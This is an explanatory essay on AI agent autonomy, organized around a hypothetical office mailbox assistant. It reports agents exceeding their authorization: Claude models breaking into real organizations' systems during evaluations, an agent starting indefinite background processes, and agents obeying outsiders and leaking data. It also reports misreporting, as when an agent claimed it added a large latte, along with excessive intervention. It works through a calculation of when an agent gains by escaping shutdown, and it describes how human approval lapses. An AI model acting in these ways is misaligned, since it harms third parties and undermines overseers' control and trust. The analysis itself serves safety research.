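A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task and not how long a system runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The opposite also happens: version C might spend four days arranging a meeting, nearly all of it waiting for replies, when the work would take a clerk 20 minutes. (How long people let agents run in practice is a separate matter.)

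Repetition does not lengthen a task either. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Similarly, sixty messages in Version D's inbox, at five minutes each, would keep a clerk busy for five hours, but D only needs to manage five-minute tasks, and GPT-4 already had a horizon of about four minutes. D needs reliability instead. If it handles each message correctly 99% of the time, it has only a 55% chance of getting through the day without a mistake. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

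The human times come from people new to the problem, such as freelancers on the first day of a job. A clerk who already knows the client and the firm's habits might finish a "two-hour" task in half an hour, so a model with a two-hour horizon may not be able to replace two hours of that clerk's work.

METR's tasks also come with instructions. Someone has chosen the goal and started the run, and for most of the tasks someone has also defined success. Nobody has defined it for version E's goal of keeping clients happy, and the office might wait months to learn whether a discount had kept a client or wasted the money. A long horizon also doesn't make a system start work by itself, whereas a ten-line script can start every morning to do a job that would take a person ten seconds.

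## When does an AI system act without being asked?

Self-initiated action is action that no human request directly triggered. The ten-line script that runs every morning is an example, although a person wrote it, chose its job and scheduled it. Version D of the mailbox assistant is another example. It also runs on a schedule, but then works out which messages need an answer. The term covers at least five kinds of behaviour, which differ in how much a person has decided beforehand.

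| Kind | What a person has settled | What the system settles | Mailbox assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled or event trigger | When to start and what to do | Nothing about starting | C wakes when a reply arrives, D on a timer, E on a timer or a step in its plan |
| Choice of whether to act | When to check, and the general job | Whether this moment calls for action | D and E |
| Subgoals within an assignment | The goal | The steps towards it | C offers a new date; D looks up an order; E sends a progress report |
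| Action beyond the assignment | The goal and its limits, stated or assumed | To go past those limits | None by design, but C might cancel a stranger's booking to free a room |
| Goals with no assignment | Only that the system should run | The goal itself | None; E comes closest, but the office gave it "keep clients happy" |

A single email can involve several of these. Suppose the timer starts D at seven. D judges that a late delivery needs attention, looks up the contract and emails the supplier, threatening to sue. The office set the timer and wanted someone to chase late deliveries, but it never authorized a legal threat.

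### Waking on a timer

OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging apps, files and other tools, and keeps it available around the clock. Shapira and colleagues explain how it acts between conversations. By default, the software sends the model a "heartbeat" every 30 minutes, a prompt to work through a checklist and raise anything that needs attention. If nothing does, the model returns a fixed reply, which the software hides from the user. Users can also schedule jobs for set times, such as a briefing at seven each morning.

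The heartbeat gives the model 48 chances a day to act, and the model can edit the checklist. An agent that wanted to set up an email account could therefore write itself a list of steps and complete a few at each heartbeat. Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, and found that they rarely or never did this. People started most of what the agents did, and the agents usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told one of them to act autonomously.

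The agents could use heartbeats and scheduled jobs to keep themselves working, but mostly did not. Faulty software may explain some of this, because the heartbeats and jobs often failed to run. But even after Shapira and colleagues repaired the timers, they did not see the agents plan ahead in this way unless a person told them to.

People can also mistake prompted action for self-initiated action. Early in the study, an owner panicked and shut down one of two agents that seemed to be replying to each other endlessly. A person had in fact been prompting them every few messages.

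### Deciding whether to act at all

A timer can make D open the inbox, but D must then decide whether anything in it calls for action. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls this the activation problem. He imagines a personal assistant that notices three things at once: an urgent warning about one of its user's work systems, several messages from relatives about an event at the children's school, and a sign that the user has been still for hours. The work warning should come first and the school messages can wait, unless they report that a child is on the way to hospital. The assistant fails if it interrupts the user three times or raises these matters in the wrong order, even though it noticed all of them.

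*Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey of such assistants, treats silence, asking, helping and executing as options in one decision. Silence is often the right choice, because needless interruptions also have a cost. Suppose p is the probability that the user wants help, F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of missing a chance to help. Speaking up costs (1 − p) × F on average and staying silent costs p × M, so the assistant should speak up when

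p > F / (F + M)

If a needless alert wastes one minute of the user's time and a missed problem wastes nine, D should raise an alert whenever p exceeds 1/10. If the action is instead an email to a client, and a mistaken email takes 27 minutes to put right, D should send it only if p exceeds 27/36, or 75%. *PRISM* (2026) describes an agent that makes a similar comparison, with separate estimates of whether the user needs help and whether they would accept it.

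In practice, models intervene too readily. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten recent models 400 scenarios from the lives of 50 simulated people. In each scenario, the model could search the person's messages, calendar, files and databases, and then do nothing, alert the person, prepare something or carry out an action. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 of the responses. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, responded acceptably 73% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 70% of the time. In 61% of the responses that the annotators rejected, the model had acted too early or done too much.

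The two best models did nothing more often than the others, in 30% and 32% of their responses. At 623 moments that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash both faced, Gemini 3.1 Pro stepped in 29 percentage points more often, and annotators found its responses acceptable 15 percentage points less often. But doing little is not enough alone. The small model Qwen3.5-9B did nothing 21% of the time, yet only 42% of its responses were acceptable, partly because it also missed occasions when it should have helped.

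Each response in this study had a single annotator, and the annotators came from similar backgrounds, so the scores partly reflect one group's taste. The scenarios also stop after one decision, and a person who welcomes an assistant's first alert might resent the tenth. Because the researchers built every scenario around a need, the scores do not measure how often the models would interrupt somebody on an uneventful day.

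An earlier test on records of desktop activity also found many unwanted suggestions. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a trained model acting as judge rejected 34% of the suggestions from Claude Opus 4.7, 41% from GPT-5.4, 50% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 85% from the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The judge had agreed with people about 92% of the time.

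More reasoning can cause more false alarms. In an example from *ProAgentBench* (2026), a person has several browser tabs open and needs no help. A model got this right when it answered directly. When it reasoned step by step, it took the open tabs as a sign of possible "information overload" and concluded that the person might need assistance.

The part of a system that decides when to act need not be a language model. Liu and colleagues trained a small program, which cannot write sentences, to read the record of files, apps and web pages and decide in about 11 milliseconds whether to activate the language model. The program also picked out the items most relevant to the task. All 14 language models they tested scored higher overall on the benchmark with this program, though its choice of items mattered more than its timing.

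### Choosing the steps, and going too far

Any agent that works towards a goal over many steps has to choose subgoals, and usually its owner wants it to. One of the OpenClaw agents spent several hours setting up an email service. It compared providers, found suitable tools and corrected its own mistaken assumptions. Nobody had listed those steps, but all of them served the task.

The end of an assignment is harder to identify. A researcher asked an agent called Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, and Ash stopped after about three minutes. The researcher then casually asked it to keep a file up to date and check that it had not gone stale. Ash started two background programs that would run indefinitely, using resources on the owner's server, and reported that the setup was complete.

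In another test, the researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Their conversation led them to design a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had requested.

Most of the failures in *Agents of Chaos* involved no initiative by the agents. Twenty researchers were trying to make the agents misbehave, and the agents often obeyed people who had no authority over them. One agent gave an outsider a list of 124 emails. Another refused to give out a Social Security number, but disclosed it when someone asked for the whole email that contained it. In a clearer case of unrequested action, an agent that an outsider had persuaded to store a "constitution" the outsider could edit sent a link to it to a second agent without being asked. This extended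 the outsider's influence to both agents.

Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. When they write that an agent "believed" something or "refused" an order, they mean only what it visibly did and what it reported about itself, and they make no claim about inner experience. They use "responsibility" to mean the responsibility of people and institutions.

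### Tests that reached real systems

The most serious cases of unrequested action in 2026 happened during safety testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis. The models were doing exercises that required them to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits.

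OpenAI had also disclosed in July of that year that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions in the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

Anthropic first explained its three incidents as something close to an operational failure, in which the models attacked real targets they mistook for part of a simulation. In September it withdrew much of that explanation. It had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the model's own run, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but during the run the model had clearly recognized such signs in only 1% of its steps.

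Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the surroundings were real. Mythos 5 then wrote more often that its target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its plan only after it was told outright in a message that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about harm to others.

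Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real, but in most replays it continued. An early version of Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon its task.

This looks much more like the reckless pursuit of an assigned task than like initiative in the usual sense. Anthropic found no goal beyond the exercise, no attempt to hide the evidence and no coordination between models. But the models chose to enter those organizations' systems without being asked, and the assignment would not excuse an engineer who did the same to finish an exercise.

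Anthropic, which built the models, based that conclusion largely on their written reasoning, which may leave things out. It has given METR access to investigate independently. In a later simulation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke such behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use are probably far lower. The two newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

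### What agents do with no task

The test incidents all began with an assigned task. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) examines what models do without one. Szeider ran six models three times each in a loop that fed each response back as the start of the next round. The models could do little besides store notes and send messages to an operator. Their prompt read, "You have no external task and can do what you want."

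Each run lasted ten rounds, and none of the models was idle. In seven runs, including all those with GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3, the model gave itself a project. In one run, o3 started from the behaviour of ant colonies, invented a search method that marks bad routes with "negative pheromones", wrote a program to test it and found four bugs by tracing the code in text, because it couldn't run the program. In four runs, the model experimented on itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, wrongly predicted what it would do first in the next round. In the remaining seven, including every run with Claude Opus 4.1, the model wrote philosophy about its own nature.

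No model asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. Szeider thinks the patterns most likely come from training on human writing, which would explain why some models did the same kind of thing every time. The prompt also had an influence. It described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so the model still had an assignment, though a loose one. With ten rounds and almost no tools, the models had little opportunity to do anything worrying.

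In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) adapted OpenClaw to run six agents for about twelve weeks with long-term memory, internet access and a budget, but no assigned task. An agent would stop if it ran out of money. At first, a heartbeat signal woke each agent every five minutes, and one agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

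For the first few weeks, the agents mostly answered messages and started little on their own. OpenClaw's standard prompt described the agent as a personal assistant and included the words "You have no independent goals." In late April, the researchers removed those words and told the agents that they were artificial life, living in the real world. Activity not prompted by a recent message then rose steeply. One agent has since composed over a thousand pieces of music, and another published a book of essays, which a stranger bought for $5.

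The researchers changed other things during the run and acknowledge that they cannot separate the agents' own tendencies from the effect of the new prompt. Their measure is also too broad, because it counts a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. This would include a message from an agent that a timer woke after 16 minutes of quiet.

None of the agents earned enough to support itself, so the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. Masumori and colleagues observe that a model that is competent at solving the problems it is given is much weaker at finding the problems it must solve to keep going. They saw no attempts to seize resources or escape containment, but people were monitoring the agents and controlled their money, so this is weak evidence about how agents without such limits would behave.

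### Does a prompt behind the action rule out initiative?

A sceptic can explain all of these cases without appealing to initiative. D writes to a supplier because a timer sent it a prompt. Szeider's models explored because their instructions told them to, and the OpenLife agents became livelier after the researchers rewrote the agents' instructions. One of those agents built a small game largely because a stranger had asked for one in a comment, though it seemed to act on its own. Any behaviour that the prompt doesn't explain probably comes from the model's training.

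These explanations are mostly right, but they also fit people. A clerk's decision to write to a supplier at seven in the morning has causes too, including an alarm clock, a job description and years of schooling. If having causes ruled out initiative, the clerk would not have any either. Changing the prompt changes how active an agent is, but this matters little, since staff also take more initiative when their manager encourages it.

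The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a clerk whose alarm breaks still wakes up, gets hungry and remembers the supplier, whereas a language model produces no output unless something calls it. The model alone therefore never starts anything, but the assistant that the office installs can, because it includes the timer.

It is more useful to ask which cause explains which part of the action. If the office changed the inbox but kept D's timer and prompt the same, the script would still send its usual email, while D would write something different or stay silent. The timer therefore explains why D acts at seven, but not why it writes to this supplier about this order. The office could then keep the inbox the same and change one sentence of the prompt. If D stopped making legal threats, the office would know it could control them through the prompt.

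### Which kind needs the closest supervision?

Actions that go beyond the assignment need the closest supervision. They happen during ordinary assigned work, can look like diligence in the log, and can harm people who never agreed to deal with the agent. Other unrequested actions need less supervision. An office can list its timers and switch them off. Needless alerts are irritating, but the user sees every one. Few businesses would install an agent without giving it a job, and experiments that gave agents no task have so far produced mostly essays, music and code.

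Wrong decisions to stay silent are the easiest to miss. If D overlooks a cancelled order, the user's screen looks the same as if nothing had happened, particularly if the software hides the model's "nothing to report". Dias Ferreira therefore wants agents to record when they decide not to act as well as when they act. A supervisor could read a sample of the messages that D did not act on.

Dias Ferreira also argues that what an agent may do should depend on its mandate, a standing authorization that the person it serves can revoke, and not on where its goals came from. Withdrawing the mandate ends the agent's authority to act for that person, while shutting the agent down ends its operation, and different parties may hold these two powers. An office that rents D from a software company should know which of them it has. (Who pays when D oversteps is a question for the law.)

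A mandate written only into the prompt may soon lose its effect. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Likewise, if D were told in the morning not to threaten anyone, that instruction might have lost much of its effect by the twentieth email.

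Limits that the harness enforces do not fade in this way, but they can be too coarse. A list of approved addresses would stop D from writing to strangers but not from threatening a supplier on the list, so a person would have to read emails to approved addresses before they went out.

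## What changes when people let AI systems act on their own?

A person who has to read D's emails before they go out may stop reading them closely after a while. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic used its broad, tool-based definition of an agent and measured how such habits change as people gain experience with one. It drew on two sets of data. The first, nearly one million tool calls by customers' agents, covers many kinds of business. The second comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and shows whole sessions, but only for that one product, which people use mostly for programming.

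### From approving to watching

A turn in Claude Code starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

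At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The manager in the office example would make the same change by watching the outbox instead of approving each of version C's emails. A bad email would then go out if the manager was away, whereas before it would have waited for approval.

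The interruptions are limited evidence that users watch Claude carefully. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of them. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input.

Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of these stops. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not have stopped at the right moments. Among customers' agents, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, where approving every step takes longest.

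### Can models handle more than people allow?

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they use in practice, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". The longest turns lengthened steadily and did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that people were giving existing models more autonomy. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic cites METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns against comparing it with the length of a turn, because METR measures how long tasks would take a human.

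The claim is plausible for programming, where tests catch many mistakes before anyone relies on the code. But turns could also have grown longer because people brought bigger tasks or because the product improved. Anthropic's staff still stepped in about three times a session, so their results don't show how well Claude would have done alone. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines which decisions people handed over to Claude in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each instruction led Claude to take about ten actions.

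Claude took about 12 actions per instruction from experts, compared with 5 from novices. An expert here is someone who understands the task, so an accountant who had never used Python could qualify by knowing exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. Sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time for novices and 28% to 33% of the time for people of intermediate skill or better. In this sample, the people who gave Claude the most to do at once were also well placed to judge the result. The sample leaves out sessions that run without a person present, which are a substantial share of use, so it is more informative about a supervised version C than about D.

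### Why autonomy and risk came apart

In the February study, Claude rated each customer's tool call for autonomy and also for risk, from 1 (no consequences if it went wrong) to 10 (substantial harm). The table shows the average ratings for some groups of similar actions.

| Work | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Regular "heartbeat" checks on computer systems | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
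| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records on request | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

An AI agent's autonomy depends on who directs its work, while its risk depends on what that work can damage. A monitoring agent may run all night unsupervised but pose little risk, because it mostly reads and reports. An agent that moves sodium could start a fire even while following a person's instructions exactly. Few groups of actions rated high on both autonomy and risk, and many of those were probably security tests.

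Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. The share for a particular agent can differ greatly from this average. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls, and a programming agent may edit files hundreds of times without doing anything its user can't undo. Version D would have a much higher share because its job is to send emails.

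Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% as having a person involved in some way. It sometimes counted human involvement where there was none, so the true share with a person involved is probably lower. But customers may also have staff who review the work later, which Anthropic could not see. The data come only from Anthropic's models, and the company's privacy rules prevented it from inspecting the underlying records by hand.

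### Do people read what they approve?

By August 2026, Anthropic had become much more doubtful about approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests to take an action, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. But when Claude presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time. This fits the finding that people make most planning decisions themselves. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise found that developers start supervising an agent while still configuring it and planning the work.

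Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A separate program that automatically reviews each action blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has since made this program the default on most of its subscription plans.

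Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and testers who were not working on their own projects had less to lose than a developer would. Those low stakes are less likely to explain the drop during a session, because they were the same at the start and the end.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Over half said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, as Anthropic's account would predict. But among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code doesn't replace reviewing the actions, because an agent can read a file of passwords without leaving any trace in the code it writes.

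Developers who gave AI systems more autonomy tended to approve more actions without a close look, and they didn't add safeguards to compensate. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between kinds of work accounted for only 2%, so two developers might give the same system very different amounts of autonomy. These findings are based on self-reports from a sample that does not represent all developers.

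Watching an AI system work doesn't guarantee that people notice its mistakes either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. In some tasks the fault was obvious because it made the supplied checks fail. In others the faulty code passed the checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed these hidden faults in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

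Better programmers caught more of the faults, but frequent users of agents did no better than people who rarely used them. Seeing a visible failure helped only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution had come in between. These groups are small, but if the same is true in the office, one embarrassing email from D would not keep the manager alert for long.

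Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. A programmer who interrupts Claude at the right moment today probably learned to spot the mistake by writing code without it, and someone who starts out with an agent may never learn to. Mitchell and colleagues want products to make people stop and think at important points, and employers to rotate supervisors and keep their skills in use. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation, and nobody has yet followed supervisors of agents for years. Still, the hidden-fault experiment fits their argument, because skill at the work itself helped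 people and experience with agents did not.

Anthropic's automatic checker relieves the user of hundreds of small decisions, but it also removes occasions to look at what the agent is doing.

### Can users predict what an agent will do?

To step in at the right time, a supervisor needs some idea of what the agent will do next. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use agents (Manus and OpenAI's Operator) for the first time. Some people split the task into steps and typed only the first, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. When Operator asked one participant to log in to a slide-making website and hand back control, the participant thought it wanted them to make the slides. "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me," they complained. Fourteen participants ran into a technical error, and many of those using Operator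 didn't notice because Operator froze without showing a message.

Both agents are old now, and these users were beginners. But reading an agent's account of its own work does not solve the problem. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), most participants relied mainly on their agent's written reasoning to work out what it was doing. One participant asked for a large latte, and the agent put a medium in the cart but wrote in its reasoning that it had added a large.

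People can also object to an action that turned out well. Pochampally and An (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw. The students gave it wide freedom to advise them and take low-stakes actions, but wanted to confirm anything irreversible or visible to other people. When it acted without showing them first, they often regretted delegating the task, even if they rated the result a success. Pochampally and An call this "delegation regret". The students adjusted autonomy to the task much more than the surveyed developers did, perhaps because the researchers had chosen tasks with widely different stakes.

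### How much freedom do products give agents?

Users can choose only among the settings a product offers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. To qualify, a system had to be able to make at least three tool calls by itself, choose its tools and change things on a computer. The last condition would exclude version B of the mailbox assistant, which only reads and drafts.

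They graded the products on Feng and colleagues' scale, from L1, where the user directs everything, to L5, where the user can only observe. Chat assistants mostly ranked between L1 and L3. Browser agents, which click and type on websites, ranked at L4 or L5, and users of some of them could not easily step in before the task ended. Business platforms ranked low while a customer was designing an agent, but often between L3 and L5 once it was running. An incoming email or a changed record could then start the agent with nobody present. A company could therefore already buy something much like version D. HubSpot's platform, for example, requires approval by default but lets automatically started agents run without it.

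Twenty of the products documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Four that run autonomously did not, and on some business platforms the customer could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Of 240 entries about safety, 135 were blank. Staufer and colleagues used only public information and what developers told them, so developers may have done good private testing where entries are blank, but a customer comparing products couldn't tell.

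### Whom do people blame?

As people hand more decisions to AI systems, their judgments about who caused a harm also change. Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested this in five experiments with people in the UK and the US, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Participants read a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts and people lose money. They then rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI had each caused the loss, and how much each was to blame.

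In the main experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions. The table gives the average ratings.

| Version of the story | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides to seek money and chooses hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

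The ratings reversed once the AI chose the means. Letting it also choose the goal made no significant difference. If people judge office software the same way, they would start to blame the assistant at about version C, which works out for itself how to arrange a meeting, and would blame version E hardly any more.

The first two versions differ in the user's request as well as in the AI's autonomy. The request changes from a crime to something innocent, so some of the shift in blame must reflect the user's intentions. A cleaner test would keep the request innocent throughout and vary only how many of the steps the AI chose.

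Another experiment swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. When the person chose the method on their own, participants rated that person's blame at about 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. People therefore treat an AI as a cause of harm but hold it to a somewhat lower standard than a human.

Carro and Lagnado also included the AI's developer, a company that in one version had skipped security tests. Participants rated the developer about as strong a cause as the AI. Their ratings of the user fell, while those of the AI hardly changed. The company escaped very little blame here, although Timaite and Castelle suspected that talk of "agents" helps companies escape it.

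In the last experiment, the AI had two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user asked only for money, participants rated the tool a stronger cause than the model, 78 to 69. The user's rating as a cause fell to 25, half its level when the story described a single system, although the user did the same thing in both versions. Ratings of an imaginary bank robbery may not predict how people react to a real loss. But every agent has a model and something that carries out its requests, so an office might look less responsible for D's mistakes just because it described D to an angry supplier as two parts.

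## Which abilities raise safety concerns, and where do developers set thresholds?

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. They worry more about losses that nobody could reverse than about a theft like the one in those stories, which a bank can trace and refund. Their best-known argument starts from agency, and the leading developers' safety policies contain traces of it.

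### From a long-term goal to a search for power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that certain means help with almost any goal, an idea he called instrumental convergence. Version E of the mailbox assistant, for example, has the goal of keeping clients happy. A bigger budget would let it buy more hampers, and access to more mailboxes would let it see which clients were complaining. If the office switched it off, it could no longer keep clients happy. E could therefore come to seek money, access and continued operation just by working out that they serve its goal, even though nobody designed it to want them.

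The strength of this reason depends on how far ahead the goal reaches. Suppose the office plans to switch E off in two weeks. E can comply, or it can secretly copy itself to a rented server. The copy has a 10% chance of surviving, and if it fails, the office stops E at once. If a surviving copy would work for n weeks beyond the original two, then

weeks of work if E complies = 2

expected weeks of work if E tries to escape = 0.1 × (2 + n)

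Escaping yields more expected work than complying when n is more than 18. An assistant that gives weight only to the next month has no reason to try it, while one that weighs every week of the next ten years equally expects about 52 weeks of work from escaping and 2 from complying. Better security raises the threshold. If it lowers the chance of success to 1%, n has to exceed 198.

Version C has nothing to gain by escaping, because its meeting is on Thursday, well before the switch-off, and an escape could only put the meeting at risk.

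In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo divided goal-directed agency into six abilities, each a matter of degree. The argument depends on all six, at different steps. One of them, self-awareness, means only that a system's picture of the world includes itself.

| Ability | What the argument needs it for | Which assistants have it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Seeing that a switch-off would affect the goal | Any version whose model can reason about its own deployment |
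| Planning | Considering long sequences of actions, including ones nobody suggested | C over days, E over months |
| Consequentialism | Choosing a plan for its outcome | C, D and E, within the limits in their prompts |
| Scale | Giving weight to distant or much later effects | E, as far as its clients are concerned |
| Coherence | Keeping the whole system working on one plan | Doubtful for all, since each run starts from notes |
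| Flexibility | Finding another route when someone blocks the first | C, D and E |

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used three conditions in a 2021 report on power-seeking AI. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model represents fairly accurately the effects of gaining or losing power over people. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that confer power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.

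Versions A and B do not meet the planning condition in any worrying sense, because their work ends with a draft. Version E does meet it, and probably also has basic strategic awareness, since a language model trained on human writing has learned a lot about budgets, bosses and passwords. Advanced capability depends on the model that the office rents, and the harness would not stop an office from running E on a very strong one.

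### Where the argument can fail

A system's goals matter as much as how agentic it is. Ngo pointed out that a highly agentic system whose goal was to remain subordinate to people might never seek power. An office could likewise tell E to keep clients happy within this month's budget and to stop when the manager says so. The central problem of alignment is whether E would then have that goal or only usually behave as if it did.

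Intuitions drawn from human ambition may also mislead us. Evolution gave people a direct appetite for status and power, so the fact that they save money and seek promotion is weak evidence that a system reasoning only from its goals would do something similar.

Ngo also argued that agency does not automatically accompany intelligence and has to develop in training. A model could in principle answer questions that no human can answer and still lack most of the six abilities. This was more reassuring in 2020 than it is now, because developers today deliberately train models to complete long tasks by taking actions.

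So far, agents with timers have mostly failed to use them for plans of their own, and agents with no assigned task have written music and essays. But in the 2026 test incidents, models broke into real companies while trying to complete a short exercise, so an agent can do serious harm without a long-term plan. AI systems can also gain power without seeking it, because people find it convenient to hand over decisions.

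Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a rough probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. The steps were that people can build such systems by 2070, that they have strong incentives to, that aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones, that some misaligned systems seek power at great cost to others, that this grows until humanity has permanently lost control, and that the loss is an existential catastrophe:

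0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The numbers are personal judgements, and they are mainly useful for showing where people disagree. For example, someone who puts the chance that alignment proves that hard at 80% instead of Carlsmith's 40%, but agrees with his other numbers, would get double his overall estimate.

### Could people build tools and leave out the agent?

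If agency is what makes powerful AI dangerous, developers could try to build powerful AI without it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in 2012, using Google Maps as an example. The program works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. In Karnofsky's terms, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool reports the action and the agent performs it. Version B is a tool in this sense.

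A driver can judge a suggested route because a wrong turn is easy to notice. A manager may not be able to follow a recommendation to restructure a firm's debts through eleven subsidiaries, and one who signs anyway gives up the protection that the tool was supposed to provide. Claude Code's users approved nearly all the actions they were asked to review, most of which were far simpler than such a restructuring.

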